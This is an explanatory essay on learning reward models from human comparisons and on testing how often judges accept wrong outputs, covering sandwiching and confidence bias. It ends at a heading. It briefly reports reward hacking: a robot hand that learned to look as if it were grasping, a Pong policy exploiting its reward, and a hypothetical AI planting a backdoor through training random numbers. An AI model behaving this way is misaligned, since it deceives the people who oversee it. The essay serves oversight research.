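# Learning Reward Models from Human Feedback When People Cannot Reliably Judge the Outputs

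## How a reward model is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and choose the better one in each. A separate reward model learns to predict those choices and gives any output a single score. Developers then train the system to produce outputs with high scores. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the language models trained this way.

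A *judge* is a person who compares or rates outputs, and a *comparison* is a judge's choice of which of two outputs for the same request is better. The system being trained is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that turns requests into outputs. The policy is trained on a score learned from the judges' choices rather than on the goal itself, and judges sometimes choose badly.

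### Goals that people recognise more easily than they define

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function returns a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that later actions earn higher rewards. An Atari game can supply that number because it keeps score, but a task like scrambling an egg has no built-in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to show why reward functions are hard to write. Somebody would have to compute the reward from a robot's sensors, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it. The usual alternative is to have a person demonstrate the task, but people struggle to demonstrate the movements of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike their own, even though they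 can still tell a good attempt from a bad one.

The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, showed this by training Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip. The researchers watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and chose the clip that came closer to a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and repeat the move. The policy had run through about 70 hours of simulated movement by then, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). OpenAI also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which multiplied Hopper's backward rotation by a weighted sum of terms for height, joint effort and backward movement. This function also produced a backflip, but it was "a lot less elegant".

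The backflip experiment shows that comparisons produced a better flip with less effort than specifying the reward by hand, not that specifying it was impossible. Christiano and colleagues had firmer evidence from tasks whose reward function they knew and hid from the algorithm. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons per task brought the policy close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the policies improved on most of them, but the Qbert policy never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch, which would leave people's comparisons with little useful information.

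### From simulated robots to language models

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the method to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Judges preferred story continuations from a model trained with 5,000 human choices to the original model's 88% of the time when the aim was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description. Summarization used 60,000 choices and worked less well. The models copied whole sentences from the source, and the judges liked this, possibly because some of them used copying as a quick test of accuracy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked much more closely with their judges and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones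 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, widened the task from summaries to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's test interface. The roughly 40 contractors they hired as judges preferred the outputs of the resulting InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion.

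Human comparisons are no longer central to training language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current version September 2026) describes RLHF as one part of the training that a model receives after its first pass over large amounts of text. Instruction tuning on written examples teaches the model to answer questions at all. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest addition, improves performance on tasks where the result can be checked automatically, such as the final answer to a maths problem. Comparisons mostly shape style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, and they improve capability to a lesser extent. As automatic checks are used more widely, people are increasingly asked to compare outputs that no program can verify, where their judgment may be the only evidence of quality.

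### Collecting the comparisons

Developers collect human comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and then use that model to train the policy. With language models, they usually begin by training the model on good answers written by people, which gives a starting policy whose outputs are good enough to be worth comparing.

The developers then take a request, draw two or more outputs from the policy and ask a judge which is best. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, such as marks out of ten, and Ziegler and colleagues had the same experience with text. Reading the request takes up much of a judge's time, so developers can save time by getting several comparisons from each reading. Ouyang and colleagues had their judges rank between four and nine outputs at once. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs,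 so each task yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.

In the 2017 experiments, a judge could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left the "can't tell" cases out of the data. In their instructions for the Atari games, they asked judges to keep such answers to a minimum. The drawback is that when a judge who can't tell picks a clip anyway, the project gains a guess with the same weight as an informed choice, instead of just losing one comparison.

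### Fitting the reward model

The judges in 2017 looked at less than 1% of what the policy did. The reward model has to score the rest, and for that it needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of output A in answer to request x. The model then assumes

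P(judge prefers A to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, judges choose A 50% of the time. If A scores one point more than B, they choose A 73% of the time, rising to 88% at two points and 95% at three. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

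The predicted preference between two outputs depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to every output for a given request leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues set theirs so that the human-written summaries scored 0 on average. The score therefore ranks an output against others for the same request but doesn't measure whether it is good. When two answers to a question are both wrong, the comparison still marks one as better.

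Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters so that the choices the judges actually made come out as probable as possible. Write y_w for the output the judge chose and y_l for the one the judge rejected. Training minimises

loss = − average of log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

over all the comparisons. Suppose the reward model puts A one point ahead of B. If the judge did choose A, the comparison adds 0.31 to the sum; if the judge chose B, it adds 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past. Where judges split, the loss settles on a compromise. If three in four choose A, it is lowest when A leads by log 3, about 1.1 points.

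As the last calculation shows, the gap between two scores measures how reliably judges pick one output over the other, which may not match how much the difference matters. A friendlier opening line that everybody notices can produce a wide gap, while a wrong dosage in the fourth paragraph that one judge in ten notices produces almost none.

The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters throughout, even for their policy of 175 billion, because larger ones needed more computing power and could be unstable to train. They also kept all the pairs from one ranking together in training. When they shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted the training data too closely and predicted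 new choices worse. Christiano and colleagues assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes slip even when the right choice is obvious and the plain formula doesn't account for that. This assumption caps the predicted probability at 95%, however far apart the two scores are.

### Training the policy against the score

The policy now produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Left alone, this process would drift towards outputs unlike anything the judges had compared, where the scores mean little. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and their successors kept it. Training maximises the average of

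R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ],

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy in training answers request x with output y, and π_start(y | x) is the same probability under the starting policy. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. If an output has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the output loses 0.3 points. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it holds the outputs near those that the reward model saw in training.

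The policy that maximises this objective has an exact form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

π_best(y | x) is proportional to π_start(y | x) × e^( r(x, y) / β ).

When β is 1, a one-point lead in score multiplies an output's odds against another output by 2.7. When β is 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. A weak penalty thus makes the higher-scoring output nearly certain to be chosen over the other, even when the difference in score is modest. The effect is the same whether the judges had good or bad reasons for their preference.

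Rafailov and colleagues derive direct preference optimisation from this formula. The method writes the score in terms of the policy's own probabilities and substitutes that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. Developers can then train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The policy still learns from the same human judgements, including the mistaken ones.

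Developers can repeat the whole cycle, drawing fresh outputs from the improved policy, collecting new comparisons and fitting a new reward model.

### True quality, human approval and learned reward

The word "reward" is often used loosely for three different quantities. *True quality* is how good an output is by the standard people would apply with enough time, knowledge and information. *Human approval* is how good it looks to the people judging it. *Learned reward* is the score given by a reward model trained to imitate human approval. Developers want true quality but train on learned reward. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) makes a related point, describing the reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate representation of human values.

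The 2017 project itself showed the gap between true quality and human approval. OpenAI describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while judges watched through a camera. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Casper and colleagues explain that the judges could not tell the difference because they were looking at flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The reward model made no error, since it predicted that people would approve and they did.

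A second failure from the same project occurred in the step from human approval to learned reward. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's account of the work, reports what happened in Pong when judges stopped giving feedback early in training. The policy kept exploring and reached situations that no judge had commented on, and the reward model scored some of them far too high. The policy ended up hitting the ball back and forth endlessly, which the learned reward rated above either winning or losing a point. Anyone watching could see the mistake, so fresh comparisons would have exposed it, which is a good reason to keep collecting them while the policy trains. Fresh comparisons would not have exposed the robot hand's failure, because judges watching from the same camera would have kept approving of it.

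On ordinary text, a reward model can imitate human judges quite closely. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of judges whose comparisons they had trained on, and 69.6% for other judges. The judges agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a judge's choice about as well as another judge would have. Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT, which they trained with these reward models, follows the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them. The contractors had not written the customers' requests and had to infer from the text what each customer wanted.

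### Random and systematic error

Judges make two kinds of error, and whether more data will help depends on the kind. A *random error* is as likely to go one way as the other, as when a judge is tired, misreads a line or presses the wrong key. A *systematic error* is one that judges repeatedly make in the same direction, such as favouring a confident tone or missing faults that take specialist knowledge to see.

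If 101 judges independently compare the same two outputs, and each has a 70% chance of picking the better one, the majority is right more than 99.99% of the time. If the worse output is misleadingly attractive, so that each judge has only a 40% chance of picking the better one, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding judges pushes that figure towards zero. Fitting a reward model has the same effect as counting votes, because the loss pulls the gap between the two outputs' rewards towards the value that matches the share of judges who chose each. More comparisons therefore bring the learned reward closer to human approval, including its systematic errors.

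Developers can compensate for random error in human judgments by collecting more comparisons. Christiano and colleagues repeated their experiments with a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the robotics tasks, human comparisons were between half as efficient as the simulated ones and equally efficient. In the Atari games, human feedback often worked about as well as feedback from a simulated judge that made 40% fewer comparisons. The researchers attributed this gap partly to labelling mistakes and inconsistency between contractors. Collecting twice as many comparisons makes up for losing up to half the value of each one.

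Collecting more comparisons would not have helped with the robot hand, because every judge saw the same misleading picture and would have repeated the error. OpenAI instead solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the judges estimate depth.

The Bradley-Terry model accounts only for random error. It assumes that judges choose the better output more often than not and that their mistakes are due to chance. Casper and colleagues warn that mistakes can be correlated across judges, which makes the usual check on data quality, agreement between judges, misleading. Random errors lower agreement, but correlated errors can raise it, because judges who share a blind spot will agree about the outputs it affects.

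The copied summaries of 2019 show how such an error can go unnoticed. The judges preferred the models' summaries even to those people had written. Ziegler and colleagues distrusted that result and called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose choices had trained it, because success then proves only that the model has learned to please them. They found the mismatch by reading the summaries themselves, which they thought were fairly poor.

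## Finding out whether the judges can tell good outputs from bad

Ziegler and colleagues caught their judges' mistake because anyone can read a summary in a minute and see that it is poor. Developers now ask people to judge proofs, programs and research papers, which a team member usually can't assess with a quick look. Before training on these judgements, developers need to know how often the judges are wrong, and especially how often they accept incorrect work. Many researchers have expected these error rates to be low because they believed that checking work takes less skill than doing it.

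### The claim that checking is easier than producing

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base their research programme on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn what people intend accurately enough. The second, which they argue holds for many tasks, is that people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the behaviour that leads to it. Evaluation may be easier because it takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights. If the second assumption holds, people can train a system to do things they can't do themselves. For example, someone who can see who won a game of Go can reward the winner without knowing which moves decided it, and the learning algorithm has to identify those moves.

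Jan Leike, the lead author, defended the assumption at greater length in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), an essay on OpenAI's plans. He wanted to apply it to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, by having AI systems do most of the research and people check it. As evidence, he noted that most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that there are many problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but can't find quickly. He also gave everyday examples. Football fans can tell who is winning, shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and employers can assess their staff's work in a fraction of the time it took to do.

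Leike's best figures come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, whose organisers sent the same papers to two separate committees. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. The committees still agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions, and 94% of the time on accepting the highest-rated papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the NeurIPS trials as evidence that peer review is a weak measure of quality, because the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions and a second run of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

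The two accounts are compatible. If the committees disagree on 23% of papers, each accepts about 11.5% that the other rejects. If those make up half of what each committee accepts, each accepts about 23% of all papers. Two committees accepting 23% of papers at random would agree 65% of the time, because both would reject most papers. Agreement of 77% is therefore about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Reviewers pick up a real signal in 12 hours, but it is weaker than one would think from the 77% agreement alone.

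Leike also lists cases where his principle fails. You can sign your name in a second, but a stranger will struggle to tell your signature from a forgery. When he used this example in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since they are very hard to produce without the secret key but everyone can verify them. The task is to sign a document in both cases, but the person checking the signature has different tools, so the difficulty of checking depends partly on how the judge's job is set up.

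### Faults that people do not know to look for

The best-known objection comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*. Wentworth's best guess is that Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 backflip paper, thinks checking is generally easy, and he disagrees. He claims that if he researched any one object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would usually find a fault he had never noticed that would have been worth paying to fix. A badly positioned screen, for example, makes the neck sore hours later, when few people connect the two. Manufacturers have no reason to remove faults that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects delegation to AI to go wrong in the same way, with people getting work that is good in the respects they know how to check but has faults they don't notice.

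Several readers replied that this argued against a different claim. Leike assumes only that judging something is easier than making it. A person who can't spot every fault in a chair can still tell that it is comfortable far more easily than they could build one, and nobody would be better off making all their own furniture. Wentworth answered that the comparison doesn't help with the risks he has in mind. If an AI system needs even one property to be safe, and people can't verify that property, they can't safely hand over the job of aligning it.

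I think of the disagreement as one about which quantity matters, and for a reward model it is the error rate.

Suppose a program takes a month to write and a day to review, and the reviewer misses a third of the serious faults. Reviewing the program takes far less time than writing it, as Leike assumes, but comparisons based on such reviews would still contain many mistakes.

Optimisation makes judging harder. In an online discussion of another of Leike's essays, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter objected that selecting the research strategies that look most promising to reviewers also favours strategies that fool them. Another replied that nobody knows how large this problem is for alignment research. Leike accepts that judges may find outputs much harder to evaluate when they are designed to deceive.

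### A proof, a program, a medical answer and a research plan

Proofs fit Leike's claim best. A mathematician may spend years finding a proof that colleagues can check in weeks. If the author writes it in a formal language, a computer can check every step, and people only have to decide whether the formal statement is the theorem they wanted. A proof in ordinary prose skips steps, though, and a reader who can't fill them in has to trust the author. One false step is enough to invalidate the proof, so reading most of it carefully gives little assurance. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) includes compelling but false proofs among the errors that current models make.

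The judge can run a long program, which often settles whether it does what the customer asked, at least on the cases the judge tries. Security is harder to judge because it depends on inputs that nobody has tried. Casper and colleagues cite Perry and colleagues (2022), who found that people missed security flaws introduced by AI coding assistants. There is also a theoretical obstacle, because Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, such as never leaking a password. For instance, no method can tell for every program whether it will stop, even though it is trivial to write one that does.

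A reviewer doesn't have to judge every possible program, because they can reject anything too tangled to follow and ask for a clearer version. This works well with an honest programmer, but less well with one who can make a flawed program look clear. Leike gives the example of a malicious AI system that plants a hidden behaviour in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick would read the training code and miss the flaw. Leike concedes that if the reviewer also can't risk running the code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

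Lay judges can tell whether a medical answer is polite and easy to follow, but usually not whether the dose is right. A patient's recovery is weak evidence that the answer was good, since many complaints clear up whatever the patient takes. Leike makes a similar point about nutritional supplements. Buyers can't reliably judge them because testing takes expensive laboratory equipment, and many products don't contain what the label claims. A doctor with the patient's history can check much of a medical answer in minutes.

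In 2018, Leike and colleagues assumed that checking an output is easier than producing it, but they made an exception for yes-or-no questions, which are common in medicine. If someone asks whether two drugs are safe together and the system answers "yes", the judge can only check the answer by finding out whether they are, which is the same task the system had. Leike and colleagues argue that asking for an explanation fixes this, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to come up with. A judge without medical training may still be unable to tell a sound explanation from one that only sounds plausible.

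Research plans are the hardest of the four to judge, because the only way to test a plan is to do the research. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, one reader listed zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil as ideas that seemed good until people had built and sold them, sometimes for decades. Leike answers that if people couldn't recognise good alignment research, human researchers would be in trouble too, because anyone who found a solution couldn't convince the rest. His point about the source of the difficulty is fair, but it doesn't make plans easier to judge.

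Kirgis and colleagues tested how well people can judge finished research under unusually good conditions. They gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one question per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. Researchers from the original teams then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents managed all the engineering but drew sweeping conclusions from small tests. One grader, Viet Nguyen, objected to the "huge leap" from a few failed signals to the claim that no useful signal existed.

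These graders needed days to judge work on a question that had taken them months, but this supports Leike less strongly than it seems to, because those months of work were what allowed them to judge it so well. They also knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and say that the demands on experts' time limited them to two papers. Their method gives developers unusually well-informed judgments of a handful of outputs, whereas a reward model typically needs tens of thousands of comparisons.

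### When the experts disagree

The graders in that experiment could point to faults that other specialists would recognise. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are concerned with tasks that lack such agreed faults. They distinguish *crisp* tasks, on which experts reliably agree about the right answer, from *fuzzy* ones, which have no clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. For example, almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, though few could define what makes it one. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement of them is also systematically flawed.

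Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light must travel. Most physicists accepted it without good evidence until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Physicists could correct the mistake because they could test the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify, and could come too late in alignment research, where the decisive test might be the release of a dangerous system.

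They worry most about judging how much a body of evidence shows when its parts depend on each other. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new system is safe. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds by 1,024. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption about how such systems behave, they may multiply the odds by little more than two. A reviewer could check every paper, find no mistakes and still be far too confident that the system is safe. Two experts could also read the same ten papers and disagree about how much the papers depend on each other, with no experiment available to settle it.

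Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument but don't measure how often experts get such judgements wrong. They do identify a limit on testing judges, though. If experts split 60 to 40 on an answer, a judge who always sides with the majority will match a randomly chosen expert only 60% of the time, whether or not the majority is right.

### What more time and pay can cure

Casper and colleagues surveyed the causes of bad feedback in 2023, and their survey is still useful, though the models it describes are long out of date. They call a problem *tractable* if developers could deal with it by doing RLHF better, and *fundamental* if solving it would require a method other than RLHF. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. For someone with a budget, it helps to ask more directly what extra time or money would change.

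Carelessness is the easiest cause to treat. Developers often pay judges per item, which rewards them for rushing, and some workers hand the task to a chatbot. Paying by the hour and allowing longer for each item removes the incentive to rush but doesn't guarantee care. Casper and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues (2022), whose judges missed over half of the critical errors in summaries of short passages despite having unlimited time. Leike discussed the same project in his 2022 essay and wondered whether the judges weren't very careful. The time judges spend can differ a good deal from the time they are allowed, so it is worth recording both.

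Extra time does little to help a judge who lacks the expertise. With an afternoon and a search engine, someone may be able to check a drug's usual dose, but they won't learn to read a heart trace. Hiring a cardiologist works better, but hiring stops helping when there are too few specialists or when none of them can judge the output. This is why Casper and colleagues class the difficulty of judging very hard tasks as fundamental.

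If the judge lacks information, developers have to supply it, as OpenAI did when it added the white lines to the scene with the robot hand. Spending money helps if it gives the judge a second camera view, a patient's record or a log of what a program did.

Of the causes of poor judgments, bias is the one that more time and pay are least likely to fix. A judge who trusts a confident tone will probably still trust it after an hour. Casper and colleagues note that when developers ask judges to choose text that satisfies certain constraints, the judges may come to prefer evasive answers with little content. Higher pay could even strengthen this bias, because better-paid judges might follow the instructions more closely. Rewriting the instructions or retraining the judges can help once someone notices the bias, but it may go unnoticed if everyone on the project shares it.

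Giving experts more time or pay will not produce a settled answer where none exists, but it may help them understand why they disagree. Sometimes they turn out to disagree about a fact that somebody can check. If they disagree about how much weight to give a piece of evidence, or about what a good outcome would be, paying for more opinions only measures the split more precisely.

Judges' errors often have several causes at once, and developers can separate them by changing one condition at a time. For example, they can give one group of judges the usual ten minutes and another an hour, or give only one group the patient's record. They can then compare how many errors each group makes, which requires knowing the right answers.

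### Running a test

A *reference label* is a verdict on an output from a source more reliable than the judges. It might come from running a program, from an official answer to an exam question, or from specialists who examine the output at length. The specialists should work separately and without seeing the judges' verdicts, so that they don't repeat those verdicts. Labels can also come from altering outputs. Leike suggests making outputs deliberately better or worse, then measuring how well and how quickly judges can tell the two versions apart. This takes little work, and whoever altered the output knows which version is worse. But a planted error may be easier to spot than the errors a model makes by itself, so a good test includes both.

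The developers then mix these test items with ordinary work, without telling judges which are which. Judges who know they are being tested tend to take more care, so the test would measure their most careful work rather than the judgements used in training. The test items also have to resemble the rest in length, topic and style. If every test item is a short sum with a wrong answer, judges will soon learn to recognise them. The sample should include outputs from the current policy, because those are what the judges will assess.

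The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that judges accept as right, and developers should report it separately from overall accuracy. Suppose judges assess 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. If they accept all the right answers and 35 of the wrong ones, their overall accuracy is 96.5%, but their false positive rate is 35%. A judge who accepted everything would be 90% accurate. The rate at which judges reject right answers also matters, because a judge who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero.

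The AI judges in the study by Kirgis and colleagues show why a test needs both good and bad items. The agents could ask another copy of the model to review their drafts, and across fifteen rounds of revision this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It also raised many of the faults that the human graders later raised, although it listed the serious ones alongside trivial ones. But both of the agents' papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would have looked just as good. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that they can't establish the reviewer's accuracy. One of the external AI tools did recommend accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight.

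When judges compare two outputs rather than accept or reject one, developers can test them on pairs in which the developers know which output is better. The error rate is the share of pairs where judges choose the worse output. It helps to report this rate separately for pairs in which the worse output is longer or more confident, because an average over all pairs can hide a strong bias toward such outputs.

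Small tests give rough answers. If judges accept 30 of 100 wrong outputs, the usual formula puts the 95% margin of error at

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 39%. Four times as many items would halve the margin. Only the wrong outputs count towards this total, so a test with 100 items of which 20 are wrong has a margin of about 20 points. To compare two groups of judges who each assess a different set of 100 wrong outputs, developers would need a difference of about 13 points before they could be fairly sure that it wasn't due to chance.

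The formula assumes that the items are independent and the reference labels are correct. Developers learn about only one kind of error from fifty versions of the same arithmetic slip. Wrong labels can make the measured rate too high or too low. Suppose the specialists mark 100 outputs as wrong, but ten of them are right and the judges accept all ten. If the judges also accept 18 of the 90 that are wrong, the test gives a false positive rate of 28% when the true figure is 20%. It is therefore worth rechecking the items on which judges and labels disagree, along with a sample of those on which they agree, because if only the disagreements were rechecked, every correction would favour the judges.

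### Agreement is not accuracy

Reference labels are expensive, so developers often report how much their judges agree with each other instead. Suppose two judges assess the same 100 wrong answers. They both accept 30, both reject 60, and disagree about the other 10, of which each accepts five. They agree 90% of the time, yet each accepts 35% of the wrong answers.

Requiring both judges to accept an answer before it passes would not help much either. It would reduce the share of wrong answers that pass from 35% to 30%, because the judges mostly miss the same ones. If their mistakes had been independent, the share would have fallen to about 12%.

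Disagreement is more informative. When two people give opposite verdicts on an answer that is either right or wrong, exactly one of them is mistaken, so their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. In the example they disagree on 10% of answers, so they are wrong at least 5% of the time on average. The real figure is 35%. Low agreement can therefore show that judges are unreliable, but judges who agree often may be unreliable too. The NeurIPS committees disagreed on 23% of papers. If each paper either deserved acceptance or didn't, the committees made the wrong decision at least 11.5% of the time on average, and nobody can tell from their agreement how much higher the true figure was.

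### Sandwiching

Testing judges on labelled items shows how often they are wrong, but not how good a system they would train or whether a given way of helping them would improve it. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test both in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers choose a task on which a model is potentially more capable than one group of people, but whose results a second group, the experts, can still judge. The method is called *sandwiching* because the model sits between the two groups.

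Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the idea into an experimental procedure. The non-experts understand what the task is for and want to do it well, but lack some skill or knowledge needed to supervise the model reliably. They try to get good work out of the model without asking the experts, revising their approach as they go. The experts then grade the outcome, and the researchers can change the method of supervision and repeat the procedure. Because the experts take no part until the end, the procedure imitates a future with no experts to ask, but the researchers still learn whether the supervision worked. Bowman and colleagues tried it on two difficult question-answering tasks, where simply letting people question a model in conversation worked imperfectly but better than they had expected.

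Results are easier to interpret when compared with both non-expert and expert supervision. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software, with users who can't fully specify what they want or reliably verify what they get. Expert supervision gives an approximate upper limit on what good judgement could achieve, and the gap between expert and non-expert supervision measures the room for improvement. Suppose experts score the work at 60 when non-experts supervise it alone, 72 when non-experts use a new method and 90 when experts supervise it. The new method has closed 12 of the 30 points, or 40% of the gap.

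The design works only if the experts are right. If they share the non-experts' blind spot, the method being tested will appear to succeed even though both groups are wrong. The results are also more informative about tasks where some people know much more than others, such as medicine or programming, than about tasks where nobody has the knowledge. A method that helps lay people judge like doctors might not help doctors with a question that medicine hasn't settled.

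### Testing judges without reference labels

For some outputs, developers have no more reliable verdict to compare the judges' verdicts with. They can still show that judges are unreliable, even if they can't show that judges are reliable. They can give a judge the same pair twice, weeks apart and with the outputs in a different order. If one output really is better, a judge who changes their mind without new information was wrong at least once. Developers can also ask two groups to judge independently and use their disagreement to calculate a minimum error rate.

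Parts of an output may be checkable even when the whole is not. Nobody can say in advance whether a five-year research plan will succeed, but someone can check whether the papers it cites exist, whether its budget adds up and whether its first experiment could detect the effect it is looking for. Judges who miss faults in these parts are unlikely to do better on the rest. Catching the faults doesn't show that they can judge the whole plan, though, because a plan can get every detail right and still pursue a hopeless idea.

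Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes for the missing labels. One is to use tasks that are hard for non-experts but easy for experts, as in sandwiching. The other is to use completed research that is too recent for the model to have learned the results in training. Judges who don't know the outcome assess the model's proposals or predictions, and the researchers compare their verdicts with what happened. This tests the kind of judgement that a research plan needs, with an answer already available. The judges must not know that answer, because anyone who has read the published paper can easily see which proposal was promising. Published projects are also a selective sample. Researchers publish ideas that worked more often than ideas that failed, so a test built from published papers may contain too few of the ideas that looked promising but failed, which are the ones judges most need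 to recognise.

For some outputs, later events can show whether the judges were right. A forecast comes true or doesn't, and a security flaw may show up when someone attacks the program. Developers can record the judges' verdicts now and score them later, which takes almost no extra work. Until then, they should report the false positive rate on those outputs as unknown rather than use the rate from outputs that are easier to judge.

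## Choosing judges and collecting comparisons

Once developers have tested their judges, they can use the results to decide whom to hire, how long to allow for each comparison, what judges may look up, whether "tie" or "cannot tell" counts as an answer, and whether to ask for one overall choice or several separate marks. These decisions affect which systematic errors end up in the data, and they can change the price of a comparison by a large factor.

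### Crowd workers and confident answers

Developers can recruit hundreds of crowd workers in a day through online marketplaces for small paid tasks, but most will know little about any particular topic. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether crowd workers can find factual errors, and whether an answer's tone affects how many they find. The models they used are long out of date, but their experiment varied tone deliberately, which studies of existing data can't do.

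The researchers had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In hidden instructions, they told the models to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language, but they gave no such instruction for some answers. Crowd workers then marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them themselves to estimate the true error rates. They left out answers where the model refused the request.

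| Tone of the answer | Crowd workers reported a factual error in | Researchers found a factual error in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the crowd workers reported fewer factual errors and the researchers found more. The researchers' figure for each of the five styles rests on about 60 of the 300 answers and has a margin of error of about 10 points, so assertive answers may not have been less accurate than ordinary ones. But that margin is far too small to explain the gap between the two groups on assertive answers, where the crowd workers reported about an eleventh as many factual errors as the researchers did. The researchers admit that they weren't neutral experts, because they had designed the experiment and knew what they expected to find.

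A separate group of crowd workers rated the answers' overall quality, and more assertive answers tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68). The correlation alone doesn't prove bias, because good answers may also sound more assured. But given the missed errors as well, developers have good reason to check whether their judges reward confidence.

### Agreement, length and formatting

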